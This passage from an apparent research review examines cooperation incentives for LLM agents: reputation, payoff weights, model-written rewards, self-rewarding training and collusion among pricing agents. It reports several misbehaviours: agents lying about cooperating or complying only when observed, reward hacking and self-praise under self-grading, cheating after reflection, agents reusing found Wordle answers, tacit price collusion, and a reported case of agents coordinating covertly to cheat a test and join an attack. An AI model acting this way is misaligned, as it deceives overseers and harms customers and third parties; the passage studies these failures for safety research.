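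A right to reply lets an accused agent supply missing context, but also lets it lie. Zhu and colleagues tried a version in which donors could report on themselves. Strong reasoning models were mostly honest, while some weaker models defected and claimed to have cooperated. If the dispute is about computing hours, the reply should cite the usage log so that readers can check the claim.

The record also has to last long enough for the punishment to outweigh the gain from defecting. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with a 60% chance of another round each time, a defector gains 2 points at once. If the others then defect against it, it loses an average of 1.2 points over one round, 1.92 over two and about 2.35 over three, so the record should last at least three rounds.

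A permanent record of defection may remove an agent's reason to start cooperating. If everyone will defect against it forever, it earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by continuing to defect. RepuNet avoids this by updating an agent's reputation after each new encounter.

### How penalties fail

False accusations are a problem even when nobody lies. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which stable reputation rules broke down once agents had seen different events, and an experiment in which people acted on gossip even when it was unreliable. Zhu and colleagues tested deliberate lies by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars. They discounted public accusations that didn't match their own experience. A newcomer has no such experience, so it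 needs access to the underlying record.

The evidence on retaliation is mixed. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the punishment an agent received was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it gave in the next round (−0.13 to 0.12). But Ren and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models often defected permanently after a single betrayal. A mistaken reprimand could have the same effect if the target treats it as a betrayal. Anonymity protects critics from retaliation, including those who make false accusations. One compromise is to hide the critic's name from the other agents but keep it in a log the developer can check.

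Habituation means that a penalty loses its effect through repetition. In a model with fixed weights, habituation would have to come from the prompt. If an agent's memory contains 20 reprimands and no loss after any of them, the agent has good evidence that it can ignore the next one. The donation game was too short to test this, since each agent made only four donation decisions. A longer test could compare the response to the first reprimand with the response to the twentieth. If the response weakens, the developer could attach a fine to repeated offences.

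Some agents also comply only when others can observe them. DeepSeek's reasoning model donated every time the recipient could tell the group, and never otherwise. This is rational for an agent told to maximise its own payoff, so developers should expect defection wherever nobody reports it. Random checks can help if the agent can't tell which acts the system will check. In the prisoner's dilemma, a system that checks one act in ten needs a fine of at least 20 points to deter defection, even if the checks are never wrong.

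## Letting agents revise their own incentives

A self-revised incentive is a goal, payoff weight or reward rule that an agent rewrites for itself. For example, an agent that loses points as a fine for defecting could in principle decide to care about the other agent's points, and then it might not need the fine. Researchers use similar language for four different procedures, only some of which change what the agent is trying to achieve.

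| Revision | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Restating a goal in a prompt | An agent replaces "maximise your catch" with "keep the lake full" | What the agent pursues, if the model follows the new text |
| Changing the weight on others' payoffs | An agent starts to count a partner's point as half a point of its own | What the agent pursues |
| Writing a reward program | A model writes code that gives robots points for approaching a target, and training uses those points | How to reach the goal, as long as a separate, fixed score decides which program is best |
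| Judging one's own outputs | A model grades its own answers and trains on the ones it prefers | At first, how to meet the grading criteria; later, possibly the goal itself, as the model's judgement changes |

A rewritten prompt doesn't always contain a new goal. FinCon's manager, for example, rewrites its investment beliefs but still pursues profit. Even when the prompt does contain a new goal, it may have little effect. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), some models facing a social dilemma were egoists and others were altruists, and this division stayed the same under every variation of the prompt.

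### How much weight cooperation needs

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, models altruism as a weight on the other player's payoff:

value to the agent = own payoff + *w* × other's payoff

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent's choices have these values:

| Its choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3*w* | 0 + 5*w* |
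| Defect | 5 + 0*w* | 1 + 1*w* |

If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 + 3*w* ≥ 5, so *w* must be at least two thirds. If the other agent defects, the condition is 5*w* ≥ 1 + *w*, so *w* must be at least one quarter. Cooperation is therefore dominant, meaning best whatever the other agent does, when *w* is at least two thirds. At exactly two thirds, the agent is indifferent if the other cooperates, and at any higher weight cooperation is strictly better. This threshold is the ratio of the 2 points an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator to the 3 points the cooperator loses.

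When *w* is between one quarter and two thirds, the agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner. At *w* = 0.5, if the partner cooperates, defecting is worth 5 and cooperating is worth 4.5. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting is worth 1.5. A moderately altruistic agent would therefore exploit a cooperator and let a defector exploit it.

Under Hashidate's payoff table, a fully selfish agent gains by defecting however altruistic its opponent is. The two-thirds threshold therefore applies to the agent's own weight, as above, although the paper's first proposition applies it to the opponent's.

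The threshold also depends on how the formula combines payoffs. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) combines them differently and gets a ratio of logarithms. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) shows that the dilemma becomes easier to resolve as the group grows, in a game where cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by *c* and raises every other player's by *b*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, an agent needs a weight of one half with one partner but only one eighth with four.

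### Why a self-chosen weight is fragile

Suppose two agents both adopt a weight of 0.8 and cooperate, earning 3 points each. If one of them then lowers its weight to 0 and defects, it earns 5. Its partner can't see the weight, so it learns of the change only from the defection.

Whether an agent would make this change depends on how it judges the result. By its current values, cooperating is worth 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 and defecting is worth 5, so it has no reason to lower the weight. If it counts only its own points, the change gains it 2 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning on each agent's own score also counts only that agent's points. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language-model agents trained this way in social dilemmas can become greedy without anyone intending it.

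The weight an agent gives to others' payoffs can also shift without training. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) uses such a weight to model agents' behaviour over several rounds, and describes it as changing with risk, market feedback and how much each side knows. The researchers inferred the weight from behaviour rather than letting agents choose it.

Making the weight visible would not solve the problem by itself, because a selfish partner that can see a weight of 0.8 still earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Visibility helps if each agent can adopt the weight on condition that the other does the same, and if neither can change it afterwards. *CoopEval* (2026) raises the more practical objection that making agents more altruistic depends on users or model providers wanting altruistic agents. A company whose agent loses money to selfish rivals has a reason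 to turn the altruism off.

### Contracts that bind

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) have agents commit in advance to giving one another a share of their future rewards. For the payoffs above, the share must be at least 40% to remove the incentive to defect. Two cooperators score 3 each and exchange equal amounts, so each still has 3. An agent that defects against a cooperator scores 5 but keeps only 3, and the cooperator receives the other 2. If both defect, each ends up with 1, so an agent facing a defector does better by cooperating. Any share above 40%, up to half, makes defection strictly worse.

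The ratio of 40 to 60 is two thirds, as before. But the points are actually transferred, so the other agent can check that they have arrived, and a platform can enforce the transfer. Selfish agents also have a reason to sign a contract that takes effect only when both sign, because it raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 3. Willis and colleagues point out that it may not be rational for a self-interested agent to adopt an internal reward for being prosocial.

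*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) links payments to particular acts. One agent proposes a contract and any other can veto it. In the paper's example, a defector pays the other agent 1.5 units. This would be too little to deter defection under the payoffs here, where defecting against a cooperator gains 2.

A contract can also bind players to specific actions. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), when two players offer identical contracts, the game's software blocks any move that would break them. Such agreements may benefit the signers at everyone else's expense. In one three-player game, two agents that could sign contracts learned to share a draw and eliminate the third, which couldn't.

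Willis and colleagues prefer transfers because agents decide on them once, whereas a contract over actions may have to specify what to do in every situation. But transfers require someone to measure both agents' rewards accurately, and the rewards have to be something the agents can hand over, such as money or computing time. The 2020 and 2022 experiments trained conventional reinforcement-learning agents, so they don't show what contracts a language model would propose or accept.

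### Models that write reward programs

A robot hand rewarded only for finishing a task may never finish one by chance, so developers often add smaller rewards for intermediate steps. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to design these rewards.

1. **Propose.** GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes 16 reward programs.
2. **Validate.** The system discards programs that fail to run.
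3. **Train.** Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy with each remaining program.
4. **Compare.** A fixed score, which comes with the task and which GPT-4 can't change, rates the policies.
5. **Revise.** GPT-4 receives the best program, its score and a written record of how each part of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 new programs.

Eureka repeats this for five rounds. It reports that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% apparently includes ties, since it matches the 24 tasks on which Eureka did at least as well as the experts. When GPT-4 received only the fixed score, without the record of the reward's parts, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. Like GEPA, Eureka uses detailed text to help the model revise its work and a numerical score to choose which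 revision to keep.

The fixed score can be a poor goal. In another experiment, a person's written comments guided the revisions for a running humanoid and changed the system's goal. The humanoid ran slightly slower than the version trained for the fixed score, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred its safer, steadier gait.

Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, extend the method to two cooperating agents in Overcooked-AI, the kitchen game from the ProAgent experiments. In their version, each agent's training reward is

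shared reward for delivered soups + λ × extra reward from the program

where λ sets the size of the extra reward, which can differ between the agents. Before training, the system checks that a program accepts the right inputs, always gives the same output for the same input, and copes with missing data. It also limits the size of the reward. The language model gets a limited number of attempts to repair a program that doesn't run.

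Only the soup reward determines which program wins. Suppose a program gives an agent a point each time it picks up an onion. The agent could keep collecting points by repeatedly picking up an onion and putting it down, but the pair would serve no soup, so the program would lose the comparison.

The system also reports how unevenly the extra reward is split, how closely the two agents' extra rewards rise and fall together, and how much their actions depend on each other. For two agents, unevenness is the difference between their total extra rewards divided by their sum (if both are positive). Totals of 30 and 10 give 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. The split matters when one agent has to pass ingredients to the other, because both need guidance to learn their half of the exchange.

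The language model wrote four programs in each of two generations. The table shows the average points earned from soups per game. The baseline was trained on the soup reward alone. The ± values show variation between games.

| Kitchen | Baseline | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 ± 39 | 180 ± 25 | 188 ± 10 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 ± 14 | 55 ± 26 | 103 ± 29 |
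| Coordination Ring | 13 ± 5 | 102 ± 28 | 153 ± 24 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 ± 38 | 322 ± 36 | 381 ± 25 |

The largest relative gains came in the two kitchens where the baseline agents rarely delivered anything. Urgun and Gungor report a nearly 12-fold increase in deliveries in Coordination Ring. Their table lists 0.15 deliveries for the baseline and 7.65 for the second generation, which would be a 51-fold increase, but the 0.15 is probably a misprint for 0.65. The baseline scored 13, which at 20 points per soup means 0.65 deliveries, and every other score in the table matches its deliveries exactly.

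The experiment doesn't test hand-written rewards for intermediate steps, so it shows that extra rewards help but not that a language model writes them better than a person. It also doesn't test the method without the reports on how the agents' rewards and actions relate, so how much the reports contribute is unknown. Since the winner is the best of several candidates, some of its lead may be luck.

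*LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to set up training for robots that must spread out evenly inside a shape, such as a letter, without colliding. The model writes two programs. One is a simple policy that pulls robots into the shape, keeps them apart and matches their speeds. The other gives a reward of 1 if a robot is inside the shape, has avoided collisions and has finished exploring the empty space around it, and 0 otherwise. Before training, a language model reviews both programs and flags any problems for the user to fix. Unlike Eureka, LAMARL doesn't use training results to revise the reward.

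With 30 simulated robots and 26 letters, LAMARL covered 58.4% of the target area on average, compared with 58.2% for a hand-designed controller and 56.3% for training with a hand-written reward. Only LAMARL trained its robots to imitate a written policy, which probably explains much of its lead over the hand-written reward. Without the policy, robots trained on the LLM-written reward still collided on the letters L and T after 4,000 rounds of training. The policy also made training about 1.9 times as fast.

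The review step is necessary because the model often made mistakes. In 200 trials, its programs matched the logic of the reference versions 68.5% of the time. That rate fell to 40% without guiding questions and to 2.5% without ready-made functions.

In all three systems, the language model writes rewards for other, much smaller networks. It doesn't act under those rewards itself, so it gains nothing by making them easy to earn.

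### Models that judge their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed this separation. Their model, based on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each question and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. Training then made the answer with the highest average grade more likely and the one with the lowest less likely. The trained model wrote and graded the next set of answers.

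GPT-4, acting as an outside judge, preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time for the first version, 15.4% for the second and 20.4% for the third. The model also became slightly better at judging, as its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. But the average length of its answers rose from 1,092 to 2,552, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that they ran only three rounds and didn't study reward hacking. The grading instructions stayed the same throughout, so the model never set a new goal, although its interpretation of the original goal could change.

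Later experiments trained for longer and found that self-generated rewards can stop tracking correctness. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. At first this worked as well as training on correct answers, but in every setting tested, accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learned to raise its grade by praising its own output.

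Collapse can also have causes other than a biased judge. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a model whose success rate on programming problems rose from 25% to 81% in 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, although the task had not changed. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the training process can cause such a decline even if the reward is sound.

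Agents may also favour their own outputs when judging them. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites earlier findings that leading models recognise and prefer their own outputs, and that fine-tuning can strengthen both tendencies. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that many measurements confused bias with quality. If a model's answers are better than a rival's in 80 of 100 cases, it should prefer its own 80 times. Only a preference for its worse answers is evidence of bias, and identifying those answers requires an independent judge or known correct answers.

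### Evidence from social dilemmas

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that lets language-model agents rewrite their own goals or payoff weights during a social dilemma and measures whether cooperation improves. The closest is *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), in which a language model rewrites the agents' policy code after receiving either a single score or several measures of how the group is doing. The model changes how the agents act but not their goals. All the agents also run the same code, so none has a private goal to revise.

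A direct test could let agents edit their weights between rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Some agents would edit in private, some in public, and some only with their partner's consent. If cooperation improved only in the last group, the improvement would come from the consent rule rather than from the ability to edit alone.

### Which safeguards researchers have tested

The strongest evidence supports using a fixed outside objective. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations eventually learned to get wrong answers approved. Including the correct answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts prevented this. Correct answers are harder to supply in a social dilemma, but a developer could use a measure that the agents can't edit, such as how much of a shared resource remains. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) similarly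 recommends grading an agent's work from records in outside systems instead of the agent's own account.

There is less evidence on limiting edits. Urgun and Gungor restricted the size and form of rewards but did not test removing those restrictions. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri et al., 2026) found that changing LLM-written rewards during training could help or harm, and concluded that the reward signal has to stay stable. Eureka avoids this problem by training a separate policy for each new reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gave no credit for self-praise in the parts of an output that should have been predictable, and based some of the reward on correctness checks by a fixed program.

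Approval has mostly been automatic. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* proposes a check after each round of training to decide which changes to keep or undo. LAMARL's reviewer examines a reward program once, before training. In neither case does a person or another agent approve a change to an agent's goals. The veto in formal contracts comes closest, since it lets the affected agents reject new incentives before they take effect.

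## Checking claims of ethical compliance

Agents that care about each other can still harm others. Suppose two shops let language-model agents set their prices, and the agents secretly agree to keep prices high. Each item costs the shop 1. Under the demand formula in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), the competitive price, at which neither shop gains by changing only its own price, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximizes their combined profit, is about 1.93.

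| First shop's price | Second shop's price | First shop's profit | Second shop's profit | Buyers per 100 potential customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Competitive | 22.3 | 22.3 | 94 |
| Competitive | Monopoly | 36.8 | 11.8 | 91 |
| Monopoly | Monopoly | 33.8 | 33.8 | 73 |

If the agents can choose only these two prices, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which undercutting is defection. The altruism weights that Hashidate uses to support cooperation would make customers worse off here. An agent that gives its rival's profit a weight of only 0.14 has no reason to undercut a rival that charges the monopoly price. The agents then cooperate perfectly, but the price is 31% higher and about a fifth of customers stop buying.

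Ethical compliance is a measure of how closely an agent follows stated rules or norms, which often protect people outside the team. An agent can therefore score well on cooperation and badly on compliance, or the reverse.

| | Agents comply | Agents break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents cooperate** | Fishing agents agree on a catch limit and the lake stays full | Pricing agents agree to keep prices high |
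| **Agents don't cooperate** | Pricing agents undercut each other, as competition law intends | An agent refuses to donate, then claims that it donated |

### What the four papers measured

None of the main measures in the COPPER, FinCon, ProAgent and CORY papers tests ethical compliance. COPPER measures the share of correct answers, FinCon measures trading returns and financial risk, ProAgent measures the game score, and CORY measures task reward and drift from the original model.

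Most of their tasks also gave the agents little opportunity for misconduct, since a chess puzzle or a simulated kitchen has no outsiders to harm. Real markets have other traders who could be harmed, but FinCon's risk alarm protects only its own account. Its tests could not have revealed harm to other traders because they used past prices that FinCon's orders couldn't affect.

CORY's drift penalty might look like a safeguard, but a low-drift model keeps its original faults along with its good habits.

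### Ways to measure compliance

The most direct method is to write down the rules, record what the agents do and count the violations. This works for a clear rule such as "do not discuss prices with a competitor", but it misses harm that no rule covers. For example, two agents that reach the monopoly price without exchanging a message have not broken that rule.

Measuring harm to third parties would catch them. Garra's collusion index does this for prices:

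index = (average price − competitive price) ÷ (monopoly price − competitive price)

An average price of 1.73 gives 0.26 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.57. At the monopoly price, the standard formula for consumer surplus (the value customers get beyond what they pay) implies that customers lose about 39 units while the shops gain about 23. The weakness of this measure is that a tester has to know what the price would have been under competition. That price can be calculated in a simulation, but in a real market it has to be estimated, and a high price may have an innocent cause such as rising costs.

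Human raters can object to conduct that nobody thought to forbid. But they are expensive, and they usually see what an agent wrote, not what happened as a result. The instructions they are given also affect their ratings. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the ratings don't measure harmlessness alone.

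A model judge can read every message at low cost, but one based on the same model as the agent may miss the same problems the agent misses.

All four methods can produce a misleading average. Suppose a team makes 100 decisions before receiving written criticism and 100 after. A minor violation, such as a late disclosure, does 10 units of harm, and a secret price agreement does 10,000.

| | Before | After |
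|---|---|---|
| Minor violations | 18 | 6 |
| Severe violations | 2 | 2 |
| Compliant decisions | 80% | 92% |
| Total harm | 20,180 | 20,060 |

Compliance rises by 12 percentage points, but harm falls by only 0.6%. A tester should therefore report severe violations separately, and needs many trials to detect rare ones. If a team commits no severe violations in 100 independent trials, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

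The results should also include task success because, as Bai and colleagues point out, an assistant that answered "I don't know" to everything would be harmless but useless.

### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is an early method that used written ethical criticism to train a model. First, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request. In one example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The same model is then prompted to identify anything harmful in its answer. It writes that the advice would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, then rewrites the answer as a refusal with reasons.

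The model repeats this process of criticising and improving its answers, using principles drawn at random from a short list, the "constitution". The researchers then train it on the final answers. In a second stage, a model judges which of two answers better follows a principle. The researchers use these judgements to train another model to give numerical scores, which serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

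Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human judgements of harmfulness. Writing a critique before revising also made the answers less harmful than revising directly. But these experiments tested one assistant in conversation. It had no other agents to conspire with and no profit to gain by breaking its principles, so the ratings are weak evidence of how it would behave in a market.

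### Moral rewards in simple games

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained agents on numerical moral rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward follows deontological ethics, which judges an act by whether it breaks a duty. This reward penalises an agent for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. Another follows utilitarianism, which judges an act by its consequences. It equals the sum of both players' payoffs.

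With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two agents' combined payoff is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. The utilitarian reward therefore favours cooperation whatever the partner does, while the deontological reward allows an agent to retaliate against a defector. An agent that retaliates meets the deontological standard but violates the utilitarian one, so anyone claiming ethical compliance has to specify the standard.

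Some of the learned strategies carried over to four other matrix games (games whose payoffs fit in a small table). *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games are too similar to the training game to prove that the agents learned a general principle.

A more serious problem with applying these rewards to a market is that both count only the players, not their customers. In the pricing example, the shops' combined profit is 67.5 when both charge the monopoly price and 44.6 when both charge the competitive one, so the utilitarian reward would train the shops to collude. The deontological reward would penalise an agent for undercutting a rival that had kept its price high. Adding the customers' surplus reverses the utilitarian result, because the total is then 116 at the competitive price and 100 at the monopoly price.

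Other work in this area also trains models on examples or tests their existing dispositions rather than giving them criticism. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained GPT-4o on decisions calculated for either a self-interested or a moral player. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) puts agents in dilemmas where a moral norm conflicts with their payoff. It also cites earlier findings that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may make a model easier for selfish agents to exploit.

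### Collusion without instructions to collude

Pricing agents can keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told two agents to maximise long-run profit in a market like the one above. The agents could see each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages, and nothing in their instructions suggested collusion. They quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. The main experiment used GPT-4, and a later check with GPT-5.2 gave similar results.

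Small differences in the prompt had a large effect. One version repeated that the agent should protect its profits, and another mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first brought near-monopoly profits.

The agents also wrote plans for themselves after each round, much as a Reflexion agent stores its lessons. Fish and colleagues reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced these plans with text about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices. Stored lessons can therefore sustain misconduct as well as correct mistakes.

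Agents can also collude by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), they did so in a model where firms choose how much of several goods to sell. If each firm specialises in a different good, the firms face little competition. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* also describes cartels formed in ordinary language and coordination through hidden messages. A monitor that only searches conversations for an open agreement would miss most of these.

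### Written warnings tested on interacting agents

Few published studies have tested written ethical criticism on interacting agents. The closest are two 2026 studies of collusion, but both used a general warning or prohibition rather than a critic that told a particular agent what it had done wrong.

Garra repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tried three interventions. The first added a prompt warning that the market was monitored. The second reduced an agent's profits by a penalty that grew as the agent kept overcharging. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the penalty rule. The third added another seller with random prices centred on the old competitive price. Each condition had seven runs with each of the two prompts.

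| Condition | Collusion index, profit prompt | Collusion index, undercutting prompt | Runs above the competitive price, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.57 | −0.17 | 9 |
| Written warning | 0.24 | −0.04 | 10 |
| Penalty on profits | 0.08 | −0.09 | 5 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 |

The competitive price was lower with a third seller, and the last row allows for this.

Garra concludes that the warning helped but was not enough, though the combined results are less favourable. The warning lowered prices under the profit prompt but raised them slightly under the undercutting prompt, where the number of runs above the competitive price rose from two to four. Averaged over both prompts, the index fell by about half, but the number of runs with excessive prices did not fall. With so few runs, the small increase under the undercutting prompt could easily be chance, and Garra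 describes the estimates as exploratory.

A second, larger study, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), compared no rules, a written anti-collusion constitution, and a public set of rules with enforced sanctions. Each condition had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of models in a market with several goods. The constitution brought no reliable improvement. With enforcement, severe collusion fell from 45 runs (50%) to 5 (5.6%), and average severity fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on the researchers' scale. Reporting the rate of severe collusion alongside the average severity avoids the misleading average described earlier.

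These results give reason to doubt that a rule in a prompt will restrain agents that profit by breaking it, but they don't settle whether specific criticism would. An agent might ignore "do not collude" but respond to "you left the northern market to your rival for five rounds, and customers there now pay more". To test this directly, researchers could send such a message after each violation, without a sanction, and count severe violations in later rounds.

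### Responsibility for the whole system

In the first example, a shop may charge 1.93, and a reviewer who saw only that shop's decisions would find no offensive language, bias or lies. Common ethical measures, such as filters for toxic language, assess agents individually and can miss decisions that seem good separately but have bad results together. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* that responsibility has to be assessed for the whole system.

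The paper presents an argument, not an experiment, though large-scale unauthorised cooperation has since occurred. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated one case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in that case about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity test, and that 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

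Hu and colleagues recommend that AI moderators handle routine monitoring while people decide ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases. They also want measures of how agents influence each other over time, because the same agents can reach different decisions depending on which one speaks first.

Assessing the whole system doesn't show which agent to correct. At the monopoly price, customers lose about 38.8 units. If one of the two shops had charged the competitive price, they would have lost only about 12.5. The leave-one-out rule behind COPPER's counterfactual reward would assign the difference of 26.3 to each agent, for a sum of 52.6, well above the total harm. Shapley values would assign 19.4 to each. A critic could use these figures to decide how strongly to reprimand each agent, but only if someone has first measured the harm to customers.

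### When feedback improves the target and worsens the side effects

In-context reward hacking occurs when a model uses repeated feedback to improve a measured target in an undesirable way, with no change to its weights. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 study by a different Pan and colleagues, in which a model kept revising tweets to increase engagement. Simulated readers engaged more, but the tweets also became more toxic.

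Accurate feedback can still lead an agent to behave harmfully. A reflection that "angry posts got more replies" may be true, but an agent that follows it will write angrier posts. The reflection omits this side effect, so a developer needs to measure toxicity as well as engagement and include both in the feedback.

Pan, He and colleagues tested a related failure, in which the judge's score for the target itself becomes wrong. GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays five times each, under four settings, while a second copy of the model gave written advice and scores. Human readers scored the same essays by the same criteria. The model judge's scores rose well above the human scores, and by the last revision the human scores were falling.

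The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores depended on what the judge had read. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores similar to the human ones. When the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier exchange, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The problem was smaller with GPT-4. These results are a good reason for a compliance test to use a final judge from outside the feedback loop and to have human raters check a sample.

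Reflection can also lead agents to break rules they would otherwise have followed. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave models tasks they could pass only by cheating, for example by making unfinished work look complete. After a low score, the model had to reflect on how to improve and try again. On one of these tasks, GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2% of the runs with reflection. The rate for other models reached 97%. A single-attempt test can therefore miss what an agent will do after several rounds of criticism. The figures don't measure how often reflection leads to cheating in ordinary tasks, because honest work could not earn a high score in these experiments.

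*COBALT* (2026) found a related problem in later models. It gave coding models faulty test cases that made correct programs appear to fail. Even the latest models it tested often changed their programs to satisfy the wrong feedback. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested agents that remembered earlier games. They played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, in an environment where they could find the hidden answer. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to discover this, but after cheating once, they almost always cheated again. Two other models did not cheat in this setting. The agents that cheated again may have done so simply because they remembered where to look. If so, a reprimand would not remove that knowledge from their memory, and the developer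 would have to delete the record or block access to the answer.

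## Testing whether the verbal feedback caused the gain

COPPER's teams solved 58 of 100 HotPotQA questions, compared with about 54 for teams with an untrained GPT-3.5 reflector. The difference could be due to better reflections or to chance. Bo and colleagues also did not include a plain retry, in which agents try again without reading anything new, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come from the extra attempts.

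To separate these explanations, a test has to change only the feedback. Researchers should also make the main decisions before they see any results, or they can choose whichever measure favours their method.

### The claim, the outcome and the budget

The first step is to write the claim as a comparison, because a claim like "reflection improves teamwork" is too vague to refute. A testable version is "After a failed order, a written reflection leads to more correct second orders than the message 'your order was wrong.'" This would be false if agents got at least as many second orders right after the message as after the reflection.

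The next step is to set the outcome measure and the test problems. A claim about cooperation needs a count of cooperative acts as well as a team score, and a claim about ethics needs a measure of compliance. The test should also include problems unlike those that produced the lessons. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that improvement on the target task alone is an unreliable reason to keep a lesson, because many lessons that seem useful contain unsafe shortcuts or apply too broadly. The booker's rule of always ordering a spare coach, for example, applies too broadly.

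The third step is to match the resources. Suppose an attempt uses 2,000 tokens and a reflection uses 500. Five attempts with four reflections between them use 12,000 tokens, enough for six plain attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts solve 83% of problems and six solve 88%. The reflections would have to add 5 percentage points to match the gain from a sixth attempt.

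Attempts, tokens and model calls can't all be equal across versions, because a reflection uses tokens and a call without being an attempt. A reasonable compromise is to allow every version the same number of attempts, set one token limit for the whole team and report the number of calls. Versions without reflections can use the spare tokens for longer reasoning, and an additional version can use them for more attempts.

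It also matters which tokens a limit covers. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. A limit on all tokens would have penalised teams mainly for reading the same instructions several times, so the researchers limited written tokens, including hidden reasoning.

Two versions with the same token limit may not use the same number of tokens. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single Gemini-2.5-Flash agent and a team the same limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, but the team produced about twice as much visible reasoning. A fair report therefore includes the number of tokens each version used.

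### Five versions of the same system

The main test runs the same agents on the same problems with five kinds of feedback.

| Version | What the agents receive | If the real reflection does better, the gain isn't only due to |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | One attempt | What the agents could already do |
| Plain retry | More attempts, with nothing new in the prompt | Extra chances to succeed |
| Score alone | The score of the last attempt | Knowing that the attempt failed |
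| Irrelevant reflection | The score and a reflection of similar length from another problem | A longer prompt or a general reminder to look again |
| Real reflection | The score and a reflection on this attempt | – |

If agents in one version can read the record of their last attempt, agents in every other version with a retry should be able to read theirs too. All these versions also need the same stopping rule. A plain retry can use the outcome check to stop after a success, as long as the check's result never enters the prompt.

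The retry also has to be able to produce a different answer. COPPER's models ran at a temperature of 0 in the final tests, where a model tends to repeat its answer, so a retry would have added little. A fair comparison would use a higher temperature in every version.

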